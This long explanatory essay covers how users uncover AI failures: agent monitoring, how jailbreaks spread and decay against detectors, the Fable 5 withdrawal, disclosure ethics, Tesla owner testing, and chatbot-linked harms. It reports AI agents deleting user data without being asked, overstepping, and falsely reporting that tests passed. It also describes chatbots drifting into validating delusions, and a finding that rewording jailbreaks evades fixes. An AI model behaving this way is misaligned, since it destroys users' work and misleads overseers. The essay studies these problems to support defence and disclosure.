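People use agents so they don't have to watch them work. Even someone watching could hardly have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. There may be a log afterwards, but few people read it. Stella Laurenzo found the change in Claude Code's behaviour by analysing thousands of sessions together, which most users don't have the skill or time to do.

A log on the user's computer is also incomplete, because it usually leaves out changes the provider has made to the model or its hidden instructions. When an agent runs on the provider's servers, the user may see only a short summary of its work.

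An agent's actions often involve more than one provider, and each sees a different part of them. At PocketOS, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor supplied the software that turned its output into commands, and Railway received the request to delete the volume. Railway's system carried out the request after finding the token valid, as it would have for any customer's automated script. Nothing in the request showed that it was a mistake, and only Crane knew that nobody had asked for a deletion.

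The main limit on monitoring by providers is that they can see what an agent did but often not what the user wanted. Deleting a folder of old notes is normal, and a provider can't tell that a professor needed those notes for next week's class. If an agent neatly renumbers the wrong document, only the document's owner is likely to notice.

Providers can detect a failure spread across many users more easily than the users can. If an update doubled the rate at which an agent deletes files outside the project folder, each affected user would see one accident and might well blame their own set-up. A provider that counts such commands could see the increase within days. It could also count near misses, which users seldom hear about, such as when an agent tries to delete a file but lacks permission. And it could automatically compare an agent's statement that the tests passed with the recorded results,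 which might have exposed the fake reports that Lemkin found by hand.

This kind of monitoring requires the provider to collect and examine records of people's work, and some customers will refuse to allow that. An agent that runs on the user's own machine may send the provider little to examine. Providers can still limit the damage from mistakes without knowing what anyone intended, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay. Railway's hidden backups saved PocketOS, but the company could not at first say whether recovery was possible, so Crane spent a weekend believing the data might be gone.

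### A year with an imperfect agent

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of making a destructive error on each task. This rate is invented, because nobody has published a reliable one for real use. Someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a day for a year gives it 7,300 tasks, and should expect 7,300 ÷ 2,000 = 3.65 destructive errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁷³⁰⁰, or about 97%.

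Now suppose the user has a backup that restores the data 19 times out of 20. The agent makes just as many errors, but the chance that a task causes a permanent loss falls to 1 in 40,000. If the software instead asks the user to confirm every destructive command before running it, and the user catches four out of five errors, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000.

| Protection | Expected permanent losses in a year | Chance of at least one |
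|---|---|---|
| None | 3.65 | 97% |
| Confirmation step | 0.73 | 52% |
| Backup | 0.18 | 17% |
| Both | 0.04 | 4% |

The confirmation step depends on the user's attention. If the software asks once per task, the user must answer 7,300 questions a year, of which fewer than four matter, and will probably start approving them out of habit. If the user then catches only one error in five, the chance of a permanent loss goes back up to 95%. It is better to ask rarely, and only about actions that are hard to undo. The software also has to ask the user itself, rather than rely on the agent to ask. Yue's agent was supposed to wait for her approval, but nothing enforced this except an instruction.

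The figure for the backup holds only if the agent's error does not also damage the backup. It would not hold for a copy on the same drive, or for one that the agent's password can delete. Baude's files survived because Claude could not reach the older versions that Dropbox had kept.

In a three-week trial of 420 tasks, this agent would have an 81% chance of making no destructive error, so most people who tried it would conclude that it was safe. They might then give it more access and stop checking its work.

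Even a perfect backup restores only the last saved copy, so the user has to redo any work done since then. It also can't undo a sent email or a payment.

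## How do users' discoveries spread, and who gets to them first?

A discovery typically moves from a private chat to a forum or chat server, and then to wider social media and the press. The developer often deals with it only after many people have seen it. This delay does little harm for most faults, such as a chatbot giving the wrong year, because nobody gains from reproducing them. It matters much more for a jailbreak, since anyone can copy one in seconds and a lasting fix can take months.

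In a sense, the developer often has the discovery first, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may hold a record of the conversation before the user has told anybody. But unless the user posts about the discovery publicly, the company has to find that record among billions of others. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use its Fable 5 model so that it can study jailbreaks, even though the policy puts it at a disadvantage with customers.

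### What each step adds and loses

The user who finds a failure has the whole conversation and knows how many tries it took. But one person can't easily tell whether a failure is a recurring fault or a one-off, and may not realise that anything is wrong.

When a user posts a finding on a forum or chat server, other people can repeat the test with different accounts and settings. Twitter users did this within days to check whether the colour of a politician's tie explained how a photo was cropped. But people tend to post only a screenshot or a single prompt, which leaves out some of the context.

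When discoveries spread to wider social media and video, they reach a much larger audience, which puts pressure on the company. Fakes also spread there, and the details get vaguer. For example, the title of Mark Rober's video called a Tesla on Autopilot a self-driving car.

Reporters can also repeat a test, as The Verge's staff did with the "disregard" fault in Google's search, and companies are more likely to answer a reporter than to answer a stranger on Reddit. But the press can give a fake more authority, as The New York Times did with the invented AI Overview about depression.

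Developers have the logs and can fix problems, and regulators can demand records. But a report to a developer can get lost inside the company, as an early complaint from India about Microsoft's Sydney chatbot did. When screenshots of Sydney's replies spread three months later, Microsoft responded within days.

### How far jailbreaks travelled in 2023

Researchers have measured how jailbreaks spread in more detail than how ordinary faults do, partly because people post jailbreaks in a form that is easy to copy and compare. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups that people join by invitation), three websites and two public datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

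The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similarly worded texts, which they call "communities". A family generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later.

One family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites. The people sharing it had asked others in the Discord comments to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection. Such a request can evidently work for months, even among strangers. But this is a single case, and the researchers found their Discord servers through a public directory, so they would have missed better-hidden groups.

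Most accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 of 803, did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, moving to newer models as they came out.

Most families also died out quickly. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average and appeared in two places. The larger ones lasted 208 days and appeared in seven. Shen, Chen and colleagues suggest that people copy the jailbreaks that work and drop the rest. That is plausible, but the figures don't establish it, because a family with more prompts will tend to cover a longer period anyway.

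The pattern was already changing before the study ended. From September 2023, more than 75% of new jailbreaks came from websites, and some families appeared only on one website. The 23-day lag is therefore a poor guide to how long a developer has now.

A later project, *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025), tried to watch the forums continuously. Between January and May 2025, its software searched Reddit, Discord, X and the code-sharing site GitHub for keywords, then used a language model to judge whether each post described a real weakness. On Reddit, it gave priority to threads with many comments relative to their votes. The researchers tested the resulting 198 items on nine commercial models.

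Gasmi and colleagues first saw 42.9% of their 198 items on Discord, but that figure depends heavily on where their software looked, and a snapshot can't track how a technique moves from one site to another. Success rates on the commercial models were low, which shows that not every jailbreak posted on a forum works. They also write that users often find weaknesses weeks or months before formal assessments do. Their main example is a famous jailbreak from ChatGPT's first months, and the 198 items, which date from a later period, can't show how long that lead usually is.

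### Copying against repair

Developers can fix some faults permanently. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, protects all its customers regardless of what their agents do. Jailbreaks are harder to fix permanently because they usually exploit a tendency that the model needs for its ordinary work, such as following instructions or playing a part in a story. The developer can block the wording that people are sharing, but the tendency remains, so another wording may work.

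Shen, Chen and colleagues found that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks they tested worked less than a tenth of the time. They then reworded the most effective jailbreaks. Changing 5% of the words raised the success rate from 47.7% to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%.

The race might go like this. The dates are invented, apart from the 23-day lag between forum and website:

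| Day | Users | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Someone posts a jailbreak on a chat server | Has the conversation in its logs but hasn't noticed it |
| 2 | Other members confirm that it works and post variants | |
| 10 | A member copies it to a public forum | An employee sees it |
| 12 | The original wording stops working | Blocks that wording |
| 13 | Somebody finds a variant that still works | |
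| 23 | A website lists the variant | |
| 30 | Most known variants stop working | Retrains its detector |
| 150 | People start again on the new model | Releases a model with new safety training |

A detector is a separate program that checks messages for signs of a jailbreak. The company can update it far more often than the model itself. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that because retraining a model is slow and expensive, its own safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

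One study measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining recovered most of the loss. Each week the researchers had the detector label the new messages itself and then trained it on those labels, with no further help from people. This cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, while the detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand. (On a service with ten million harmless messages a day, that would still mean 10,000 false alarms.)

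A detector can train itself this way only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones. In 2023 most did, as you would expect when people mainly copy and adapt each other's work. For completely new techniques, Piet and colleagues built a second system that separates the technique in a suspicious message from the request it came with. The system then applies the technique to other requests the model should refuse and checks whether the model answers them. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall, more than the first system, but caught some new kinds that the first had missed.

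These results probably overstate how well the defence works. The researchers had no access to a company's real traffic, so they used users' votes on a website to estimate how common many of the jailbreaks were. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to get past the detector, but on a live service, people notice when a prompt stops working and start changing it.

### A finding that went straight to the government

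In June 2026 a report of a jailbreak reached the US government without first being posted on a forum. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes an urgent report from Amazon and a scramble inside the White House, and raises the question of why Amazon would do this to a company in which it is a major investor.

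This route was fast, but much information was lost along the way. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic wrote that evening that it had received only verbal evidence. The company had to work out which report the government probably meant. Anthropic argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

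Anthropic had an interest in saying so. It gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and said she was not being paid for her opinion. In remarks that Willison collected, Moussouris described the behaviour as the model "working as intended" for people who defend software. She also argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

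Later events partly support her view. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new detector that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which makes the product somewhat worse for honest users. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and users got the model back the next day. Even with the company and the government both working on it, the repair for this one technique took more than two weeks.

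SecurityWeek reported that a tester known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. 0DIN, a company with its own scanner for such weaknesses, blamed Pliny's viral post for the government's decision. Anthropic and Axios both trace the decision to Amazon's report, which outsiders could not see. They are more likely to be right, since Anthropic dealt directly with the government and with Amazon.

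0DIN also tried a catalogue of known jailbreaks on three of Anthropic's models. 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The withdrawal cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. Even so, the drop is large enough to suggest that a newer model can resist many of the jailbreaks people have already shared, although some still work.

### Warnings and workarounds among car owners

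Car owners use forums and video channels to warn each other, for example, that the latest software takes the wrong lane at a certain junction. Other owners can then be ready to brake there, and if several report the same problem, a regulator has something to investigate.

Video is especially useful for this, because it can show the road, the speed and the car's display together. Viewers can also repeat a filmed test, as Kyle Paul did with Rober's painted wall.

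Still, YouTubers who depend on views have little reason to publish an hour of uneventful driving. Those whom Tesla picked for the first FSD trials may also have been reluctant to criticise the company.

The other kind of knowledge is how to get round the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Several of the owners interviewed in 2022 had done this. An owner who has defeated the check wants the trick to keep working and is unlikely to mention it in a complaint to the regulator, whereas one who finds a dangerous junction wants the manufacturer to fix it. The Discord users who asked each other to keep quiet also wanted their tricks to keep working. Manufacturers and regulators therefore have to look for workarounds themselves, and an obvious place to start is wherever owners swap advice.

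### Post it now or tell the company first?

Probably the best reason to post in public is that companies sometimes ignore private reports, which leaves testers few other options. Shen, Chen and colleagues sent their findings to five organisations, including OpenAI, and only one had acknowledged them by the time they submitted their paper. More recently, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a security researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still worked and that the company did not answer emails about it. The researcher and colleagues at a software security centre had described several such techniques in July. The complaint gives only the researcher's side.

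Posting also warns other users and lets them check the claim. For ordinary faults, it has hardly any drawbacks. People who read about ChatGPT's flattery could discount its praise, and people who read about the PocketOS deletion could check what their own access tokens allowed.

The readers of a post about a jailbreak may include people who want to use it. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Both cases show that some people who would do serious harm are looking for working techniques, though neither proves that the attackers learned their methods from public posts.

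Copying can also spread the damage beyond one company. In the 2023 tests, five jailbreaks worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The best ones, which people had written for ChatGPT, also worked at least 91% of the time on each of four other developers' models. Reporting such a technique only to OpenAI therefore leaves the other companies unprepared, while posting it publicly exposes all of them on the same day.

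A tester can also announce a discovery and keep the method private. Pliny reportedly did this in July 2026, withholding a technique until it was disclosed to the developers. Such an announcement puts some pressure on the company without giving out instructions. But other users can't check the claim and have to rely on the tester's reputation, and rivals learn that there is something to find.

How long a tester should wait before publishing a technique depends on how easily other people would find it. Suppose a public post leads to 100 misuses a day and embarrasses the company into fixing the fault in 15 days, for a total of 1,500 misuses. If the tester keeps quiet, perhaps only five misuses a day occur, by people who found the technique on their own. The company could then take 300 days to fix the fault before secrecy did more harm than posting. If the technique is so obvious that 50 misuses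 a day would occur without the post, the limit falls to 30 days.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody outside the company could estimate them well, but they show why secrecy needs a time limit. In ordinary software security, people who find a flaw often give the maker about 90 days and then publish, whether or not a repair is ready. AI Frontiers calls for AI companies and testers to adopt similar norms. A fixed deadline works best when the company can finish the repair, but a jailbreak may have only a partial one. Publishing on day 90 could then expose a weakness that will last until the next model.

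The way a company ranks reports can also affect a tester's decision. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It adds up four scores: how much the technique helps an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for availability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

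That is a reasonable way to measure danger, but Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond, so the same technique may get a faster response after the tester posts it than before. The company can raise a score at its discretion, for instance when a repair is unlikely soon. It could also promise to answer confidential reports by a fixed date, whatever their score. Some companies pay for private reports, which gives testers another reason to wait before posting.

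## What harm can users do by testing limits where the stakes are high?

Users who test AI systems on public roads or on their own health can injure or kill themselves and others. The others at risk are people nearby who never agreed to take part, people who copy the test, and people who trust a system because someone else's test made it look safe.

The tester chooses to take the risk, though perhaps without understanding it, but a pedestrian has no choice. The pedestrian can't tell whether the driver of an approaching car is about to brake or is waiting to see whether the software will. People who copy a test may leave out precautions that the original tester took off camera. Harm to people who only watch the tests is the hardest to count, because nobody would connect a resulting crash with a video. For example, a parent who has watched a video of a car stopping for a child may pay less attention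 when driving past a school.

### Owners compared with trained test drivers

Companies that test self-driving prototypes usually put a trained employee behind the wheel to take over if the software fails, but this does not always work. In March 2018, a prototype Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a safety driver on board. According to Vice, government safety officials found that the driver's inattention, faulty software and the company's culture had all contributed. Smerconish's *Tesla’s Autonomous Vehicle Testing Makes Everyone a Crash Test Dummy* puts most of the blame on a company that valued collecting data above public safety.

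Lessons from that crash went into SAE International's guidance for test drivers, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (J3018, 2020). It applies only to prototypes at Levels 3 to 5 and explicitly excludes Level 2, so it does not cover owners who test driver assistance, or even a carmaker's own staff when they test it. It is still a useful standard for judging owners' tests, because an owner and a test driver do much the same job. Both watch software that usually works and have to act quickly when it doesn't.

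The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, has published more detailed advice on choosing and training these drivers. The table combines AVSC (2019) with the list of J3018's topics in *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024).

| | Trained test driver | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Checks on driving experience, driving record, mindset and criminal background | Anyone who buys the car and the software; for a time, Tesla also required a high safety score |
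| Training | Classroom, simulator and closed track, then supervised driving on public roads | Written warnings |
| Time at the wheel | The company manages the driver's workload | The owner decides |
| Monitoring | The company watches the driver, holds a debriefing after the test and repeats the evaluation periodically | The car's automatic attention checks, which some owners have defeated with weights |
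| Stopping | An inspection before each trip and a set procedure after an incident | The owner decides |

Individual companies add their own rules. Waymo, for example, described a programme to manage the fatigue of its trained operators in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

AVSC recommends fault-injection training on a closed course, in which somebody deliberately makes the system fail while the trainee supervises it. This shows whether the driver catches the error where missing it hurts nobody. *SAE J3018 for operational safety* criticises J3018 for seeming to assume that a trained driver will be an effective one, and advises companies to measure drivers' effectiveness as well. Nobody measures this for individual owners, who may not learn that they react poorly until they crash.

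Fatigue also sets in quickly. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), a test-track study of tired drivers in a Level 3 prototype, cites earlier research in which sleepiness, mind-wandering and poorer vigilance appeared after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving, which is shorter than many commutes.

Some experts think owners should have fallen under the rules for test drivers all along. Widen and Koopman argue in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* that FSD Beta was really a Level 3 or 4 system, given what it could do, and that using customers to test such a system on public highways would break the law. Tesla classed it as Level 2 because the driver had to supervise at all times. But a test driver in a prototype also has to supervise at all times, so the need for supervision doesn't by itself show that a product is finished.

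### Tests on real children, 2022

In August 2022 the Dawn Project, a group that wanted FSD banned, announced a test with child-sized mannequins that it said showed Teslas using FSD would "indiscriminately mow down children". Dan O'Dowd, who runs the group, also supplies the car industry. According to Fortune (2022), Tesla's lawyers demanded that the group take down its video of the test, citing a claim by the website Electrek that FSD had never been switched on. The Dawn Project had already answered that claim with a sworn statement that FSD was on.

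Some Tesla supporters then decided to repeat the test with their own children. *YouTube removes video that tests Tesla’s Full Self-Driving beta against real kids* (2022) describes a video in which Tad Park, a Tesla owner and investor, drove a Model 3 towards one of his children, who was standing in the road, and then towards another who was crossing it. The car stopped. Park said he had taken extensive precautions and that the children were never in danger.

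YouTube removed at least two such videos after the broadcaster CNBC asked about them. Tesla North's *YouTube Removes Tesla FSD Beta Test Video with Kids* (2022) reports that YouTube told CNBC it doesn't allow content that shows a minor "participating in dangerous activities" or encourages minors to do so. The ban on encouraging minors covers imitation. Popular Science's *YouTube removes video of Tesla superfan testing autopilot safety on a child* found that similar clips were still available.

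NHTSA said that consumers "should never attempt to create their own test scenarios", and especially should not use children, according to CarAdvice's *Videos of children being used in Tesla safety test pulled from YouTube*.

Besides being dangerous, these tests could prove very little. If a car stops twice in two tries, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than 78% of the time. After 20 successful stops, the limit would still be about 14%, and nobody would accept a car that hits one child in seven. Viewers could have learned much only if the car had failed to stop.

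Nedelea (2022) remarks in *Videos Of Tesla Owners Using Children To Test FSD Removed From YouTube* that the owners should have used mannequins. The software may not recognise a mannequin as a person, and a failure would then prove nothing, so testers would have reason to build a more lifelike one. The videos could also mislead viewers about how the software performs in ordinary traffic, because the cars were moving slowly and a driver was waiting for something to go wrong.

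### A thousand uncaught errors a month

A small risk to each driver can add up to a great deal of harm across a fleet. If 100,000 owners each drive 1,000 miles a month with a driver-assistance system on, they cover 100 million miles. If the system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, it makes 100,000 of them a month. If the supervising drivers miss one error in 100, they fail to catch 1,000 a month.

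These numbers are invented, and an uncaught error does not always cause a crash, since the other lane may be empty or someone else may brake in time. But the example shows why owners learn so little from their own experience. Each owner meets about one dangerous error a month and misses one about every eight years. Around 89% of owners would go a year without missing any, and could honestly tell their friends that they always catch the car's mistakes.

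A company with 500 test drivers, each covering 2,000 miles a month, would log one million miles a month and encounter 1,000 dangerous errors. If those drivers were no better than the owners at catching errors, they would miss ten. If training cut their miss rate to one in 1,000, they would miss one. Driving fewer miles accounts for a factor of 100 in the drop from the owners' 1,000 uncaught errors to one, and training accounts for a factor of ten. But the owners' 100 million miles are also why they are so good at finding rare failures.

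Suppose the company now improves the software until it makes a dangerous error only once in 10,000 miles:

| Software | Share of errors the driver misses | Dangerous errors a month | Uncaught errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Improved, driver as alert as before | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Improved, driver less alert | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Improved, driver hardly watching | 1 in 4 | 10,000 | 2,500 |

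If drivers stay as alert as before, the improvement prevents 900 uncaught errors a month. If they relax enough to miss one in ten errors, it prevents none, and if they miss one in four, the roads are more dangerous than before.

The miss rate will probably rise with the improved software, because an owner has to step in only about once every ten months, compared with about once a month with the original. Watching for something so rare is tiring and dull, and the owner gets hardly any practice at taking over. Each uneventful trip also gives the owner more reason to think watching is unnecessary. In Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025), a lawyer who warns owners to pay attention in case the technology fails says they usually reply that "the vehicle doesn't need me at all". Many of the Tesla owners interviewed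 in 2022 took their eyes off the road with Autopilot but not with the much less reliable FSD Beta.

It is uncertain how quickly the miss rate rises, and the rise may not cancel out all the benefit of better software. The miss rate stops mattering once a system needs no supervision. The dangerous period is before then, when the software works well enough to bore the driver but still needs the driver's help.

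The calculation also leaves out the mistakes owners would have made driving the same miles themselves, so the 1,000 uncaught errors don't measure the extra harm. Measuring that would require comparing crashes with the system on to crashes without it, on similar roads and in similar cars.

### Deliberate tests and ordinary reliance

Most drivers use driver assistance to get somewhere, and in most of the known crashes with it on, nothing suggests that the driver was testing the car. It would therefore be wrong to count every such crash as a failed test.

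In July 2025, an 82-year-old man died in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, when a Tesla Model 3 went through a stop sign and hit his car. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA that marked the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) traced a similar report on a head-on crash in August 2026 that killed a 68-year-old man. Tesla had details redacted from the public versions of both reports. Neither report describes what the driver was trying to do.

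A crash that happens with the software "engaged" was not necessarily caused by it. Carmakers must report a fatal crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In Texas, a Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

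Deliberate testing may well cause fewer crashes than ordinary reliance on the system. People who rely on it drive far more miles, and testers expect failures and may watch more closely. The owner who tested FSD Beta at 6:30 on a Sunday morning probably endangered others less than a commuter who has stopped looking at the road. Nobody has the data to check this, because crash reports don't record why the driver had the system on.

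### An experiment with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a case report by the patient's doctors, describes a man of 60 with no psychiatric history who had poisoned himself with sodium bromide. He went to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating. He tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

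He had read about the harm that table salt, or sodium chloride, can do. He noticed that all the advice was about eating less sodium, and decided to cut out chloride instead, in what the report calls a "personal experiment". After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. His blood bromide level reached 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Bromide also interferes with a common blood test for chloride, so his chloride level at first appeared too high. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

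The man was testing a diet rather than the chatbot, so this isn't strictly informal probing. He used the chatbot's answer to design an experiment on himself. Unlike a trained test driver, he had nobody to review the plan, watch for symptoms or set a stopping point. A driver usually sees a dangerous error at once, but bromide builds up over weeks. It also causes paranoia and confusion, which impaired the judgement he needed to end the experiment.

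It is uncertain how much of this was ChatGPT's fault. The doctors had no record of the conversation, and they think the answer the man read, that chloride could be swapped for bromide, was probably about other uses such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer noted that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account more believable, although it can't show what answer he received, and the model was already old when the report came out. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI pointed to its terms when asked about the case. Under those terms, the service is not for diagnosing or treating illness, and users should not rely on it as their only source of facts.

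A test can also mislead the tester. The man in this case may well have felt fine for the first few weeks and taken that as a sign that the diet was safe.

### Users who keep pressing a chatbot

Jailbreakers treat a refusal as a puzzle. A user in distress may try just as hard to get past a refusal without thinking of it as a test, and is much more likely to believe the answer and act on it.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. She was trying to reach her dead brother. The chatbot at first told her there were limits to what was possible, but after she kept pressing, it encouraged the idea and reassured her that she was not crazy. In a summary of the case, Pierre lists possible risk factors, including very heavy use, lack of sleep and a belief that the chatbot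 has human or godlike qualities.

One case can't establish that the chatbot caused the illness. Pierre and colleagues say that in such reports it remains unclear how far chatbots bring on new psychosis and how far they worsen an existing problem. Someone becoming ill may also use a chatbot more because of the illness.

Repeated attempts make a safeguard more likely to fail. Suppose a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request 98 times out of 100. If each attempt is independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. In a single long conversation the attempts aren't independent, and the odds may be worse, since each message can move the model further from its usual behaviour. Lonely or sleepless people are the most likely to have long conversations, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in them.

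So a developer can't judge these safeguards by how well they work against a healthy tester who tries a few times and moves on. If someone asks the same harmful question fifty times, the repetition itself is also a reason to offer them help, whether or not the model keeps refusing.

### Does releasing unfinished software make the public do the testing?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has explained the public beta of FSD by saying that the company's own testers could not cover "all hardware configs in all conditions". Stanford CIS (2021) quotes him alongside Tesla's warnings to beta users, and argues that the company was enlisting its customers as test drivers. Musk is right that internal tests can't cover everything. The objection is that Tesla gave customers a dangerous job that other companies pay trained people to do, and exposed everyone near those customers to part of the risk.

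Many critics made this objection when the beta began. Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech* (2020) reported that a coalition of self-driving companies, nonprofits and academics had said that "using untrained consumers to validate beta-level software on public roads is dangerous". Some of the coalition's members compete with Tesla. Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, raised the same concern in *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*.

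The owners accepted lengthy terms and Tesla had warned them by email, so those who understood the warning arguably gave informed consent. But Tesla had also told them, in a caption in a 2016 video, that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, it later emerged that the footage was staged.

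The owners' consent doesn't cover anyone else. As a writer for Vice put it, "I never signed any terms and conditions." The lack of consent doesn't settle the matter alone, because nobody asks pedestrians to consent to learner drivers either. But the public accepts learners under conditions that lawmakers have set, such as a permit and a qualified person in the car, while the company sets most of the conditions for an owner trying out unfinished Level 2 software.

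Another reply is that the car can monitor the driver. In the example above, if monitoring cut the share of errors drivers miss from one in ten to one in 100, it would prevent 900 uncaught errors a month, as many as a tenfold improvement in the software would prevent if drivers' alertness didn't change. A camera can detect where a driver is looking, but not whether the driver is thinking about the road. Monitoring also can't help if the car swerves too suddenly for even an attentive driver to react, one of the issues NHTSA is investigating.

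The most ambitious reply is that public testing saves lives, because more data makes the software better sooner. Suppose public testing causes five extra deaths a month for two years, or 120 in all. If it brings forward by six months a system that prevents 30 deaths a month, it saves 180 people, but if it brings the system forward by only three months, it saves 90 and does more harm than good. Even when more people are saved than killed, they are different people, and many of those who die will not have agreed to the risk.

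So the argument depends on how much sooner the system improves than it would with trained drivers, and on how much harm it does while it is unfinished. Tesla says that FSD is already much safer than human driving, and so does no such harm.

### The dispute over Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla's chief financial officer has reportedly claimed that a car using FSD is "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Musk has shown a chart with the claim of 85% fewer crashes. In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA that the analysis behind such claims was weak and misleading. Their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) draws largely on a Reuters investigation.

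Its plainest criticism is that Tesla compared two different kinds of crash. Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars, but used federal data on crashes that required a tow for other cars, which include many milder crashes. Suppose two fleets are equally safe, and one in three towed crashes also sets off an airbag. Counting only airbag crashes for the first fleet and all towed crashes for the second would make the first look three times as safe. The senators point out that federal data on airbag crashes were available.

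Tesla also compared its cars with the average car on American roads, which is much older. Newer cars of many makes have features such as automatic braking that prevent crashes or make them less severe, so part of the difference may be due to those features rather than FSD.

A third problem is that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If the car drifts towards a barrier, and the driver grabs the wheel and crashes seven seconds later, Tesla counts this as a crash without FSD. But the longer window includes some crashes that the software had nothing to do with. The senators don't say how many crashes happen between five and 30 seconds after FSD turns off, so the size of the effect is unknown.

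Tesla depends on its cars to send records of their crashes. If a crash destroys a car's communications equipment, Tesla may receive no record, so the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing from its data.

Even a perfect count of crashes would measure the software and the supervising driver together. The owner who told interviewers about 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip could have had no crashes at all. Drivers can also switch FSD off whenever the road gets difficult, and those harder miles then count as human driving. A low crash rate therefore doesn't show that the car is safe when nobody is paying attention, though some owners may read it that way.

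None of this shows that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. The letter also quotes former Tesla workers who labelled video from the cars. They described a crash into a concrete wall and near misses with children, and one said they would not ride in a Tesla robotaxi even if paid. These workers saw many failures, but their accounts, like a collection of screenshots, can't establish a crash rate.

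NHTSA can't easily settle the question from its routine crash reports because it doesn't require companies to report miles driven. The senators asked it to start requiring this. Until somebody outside Tesla can make a fair comparison, the claim that public testing has saved lives remains unproven, and the "10x" figure doesn't justify being less attentive.

### The Benavides verdict

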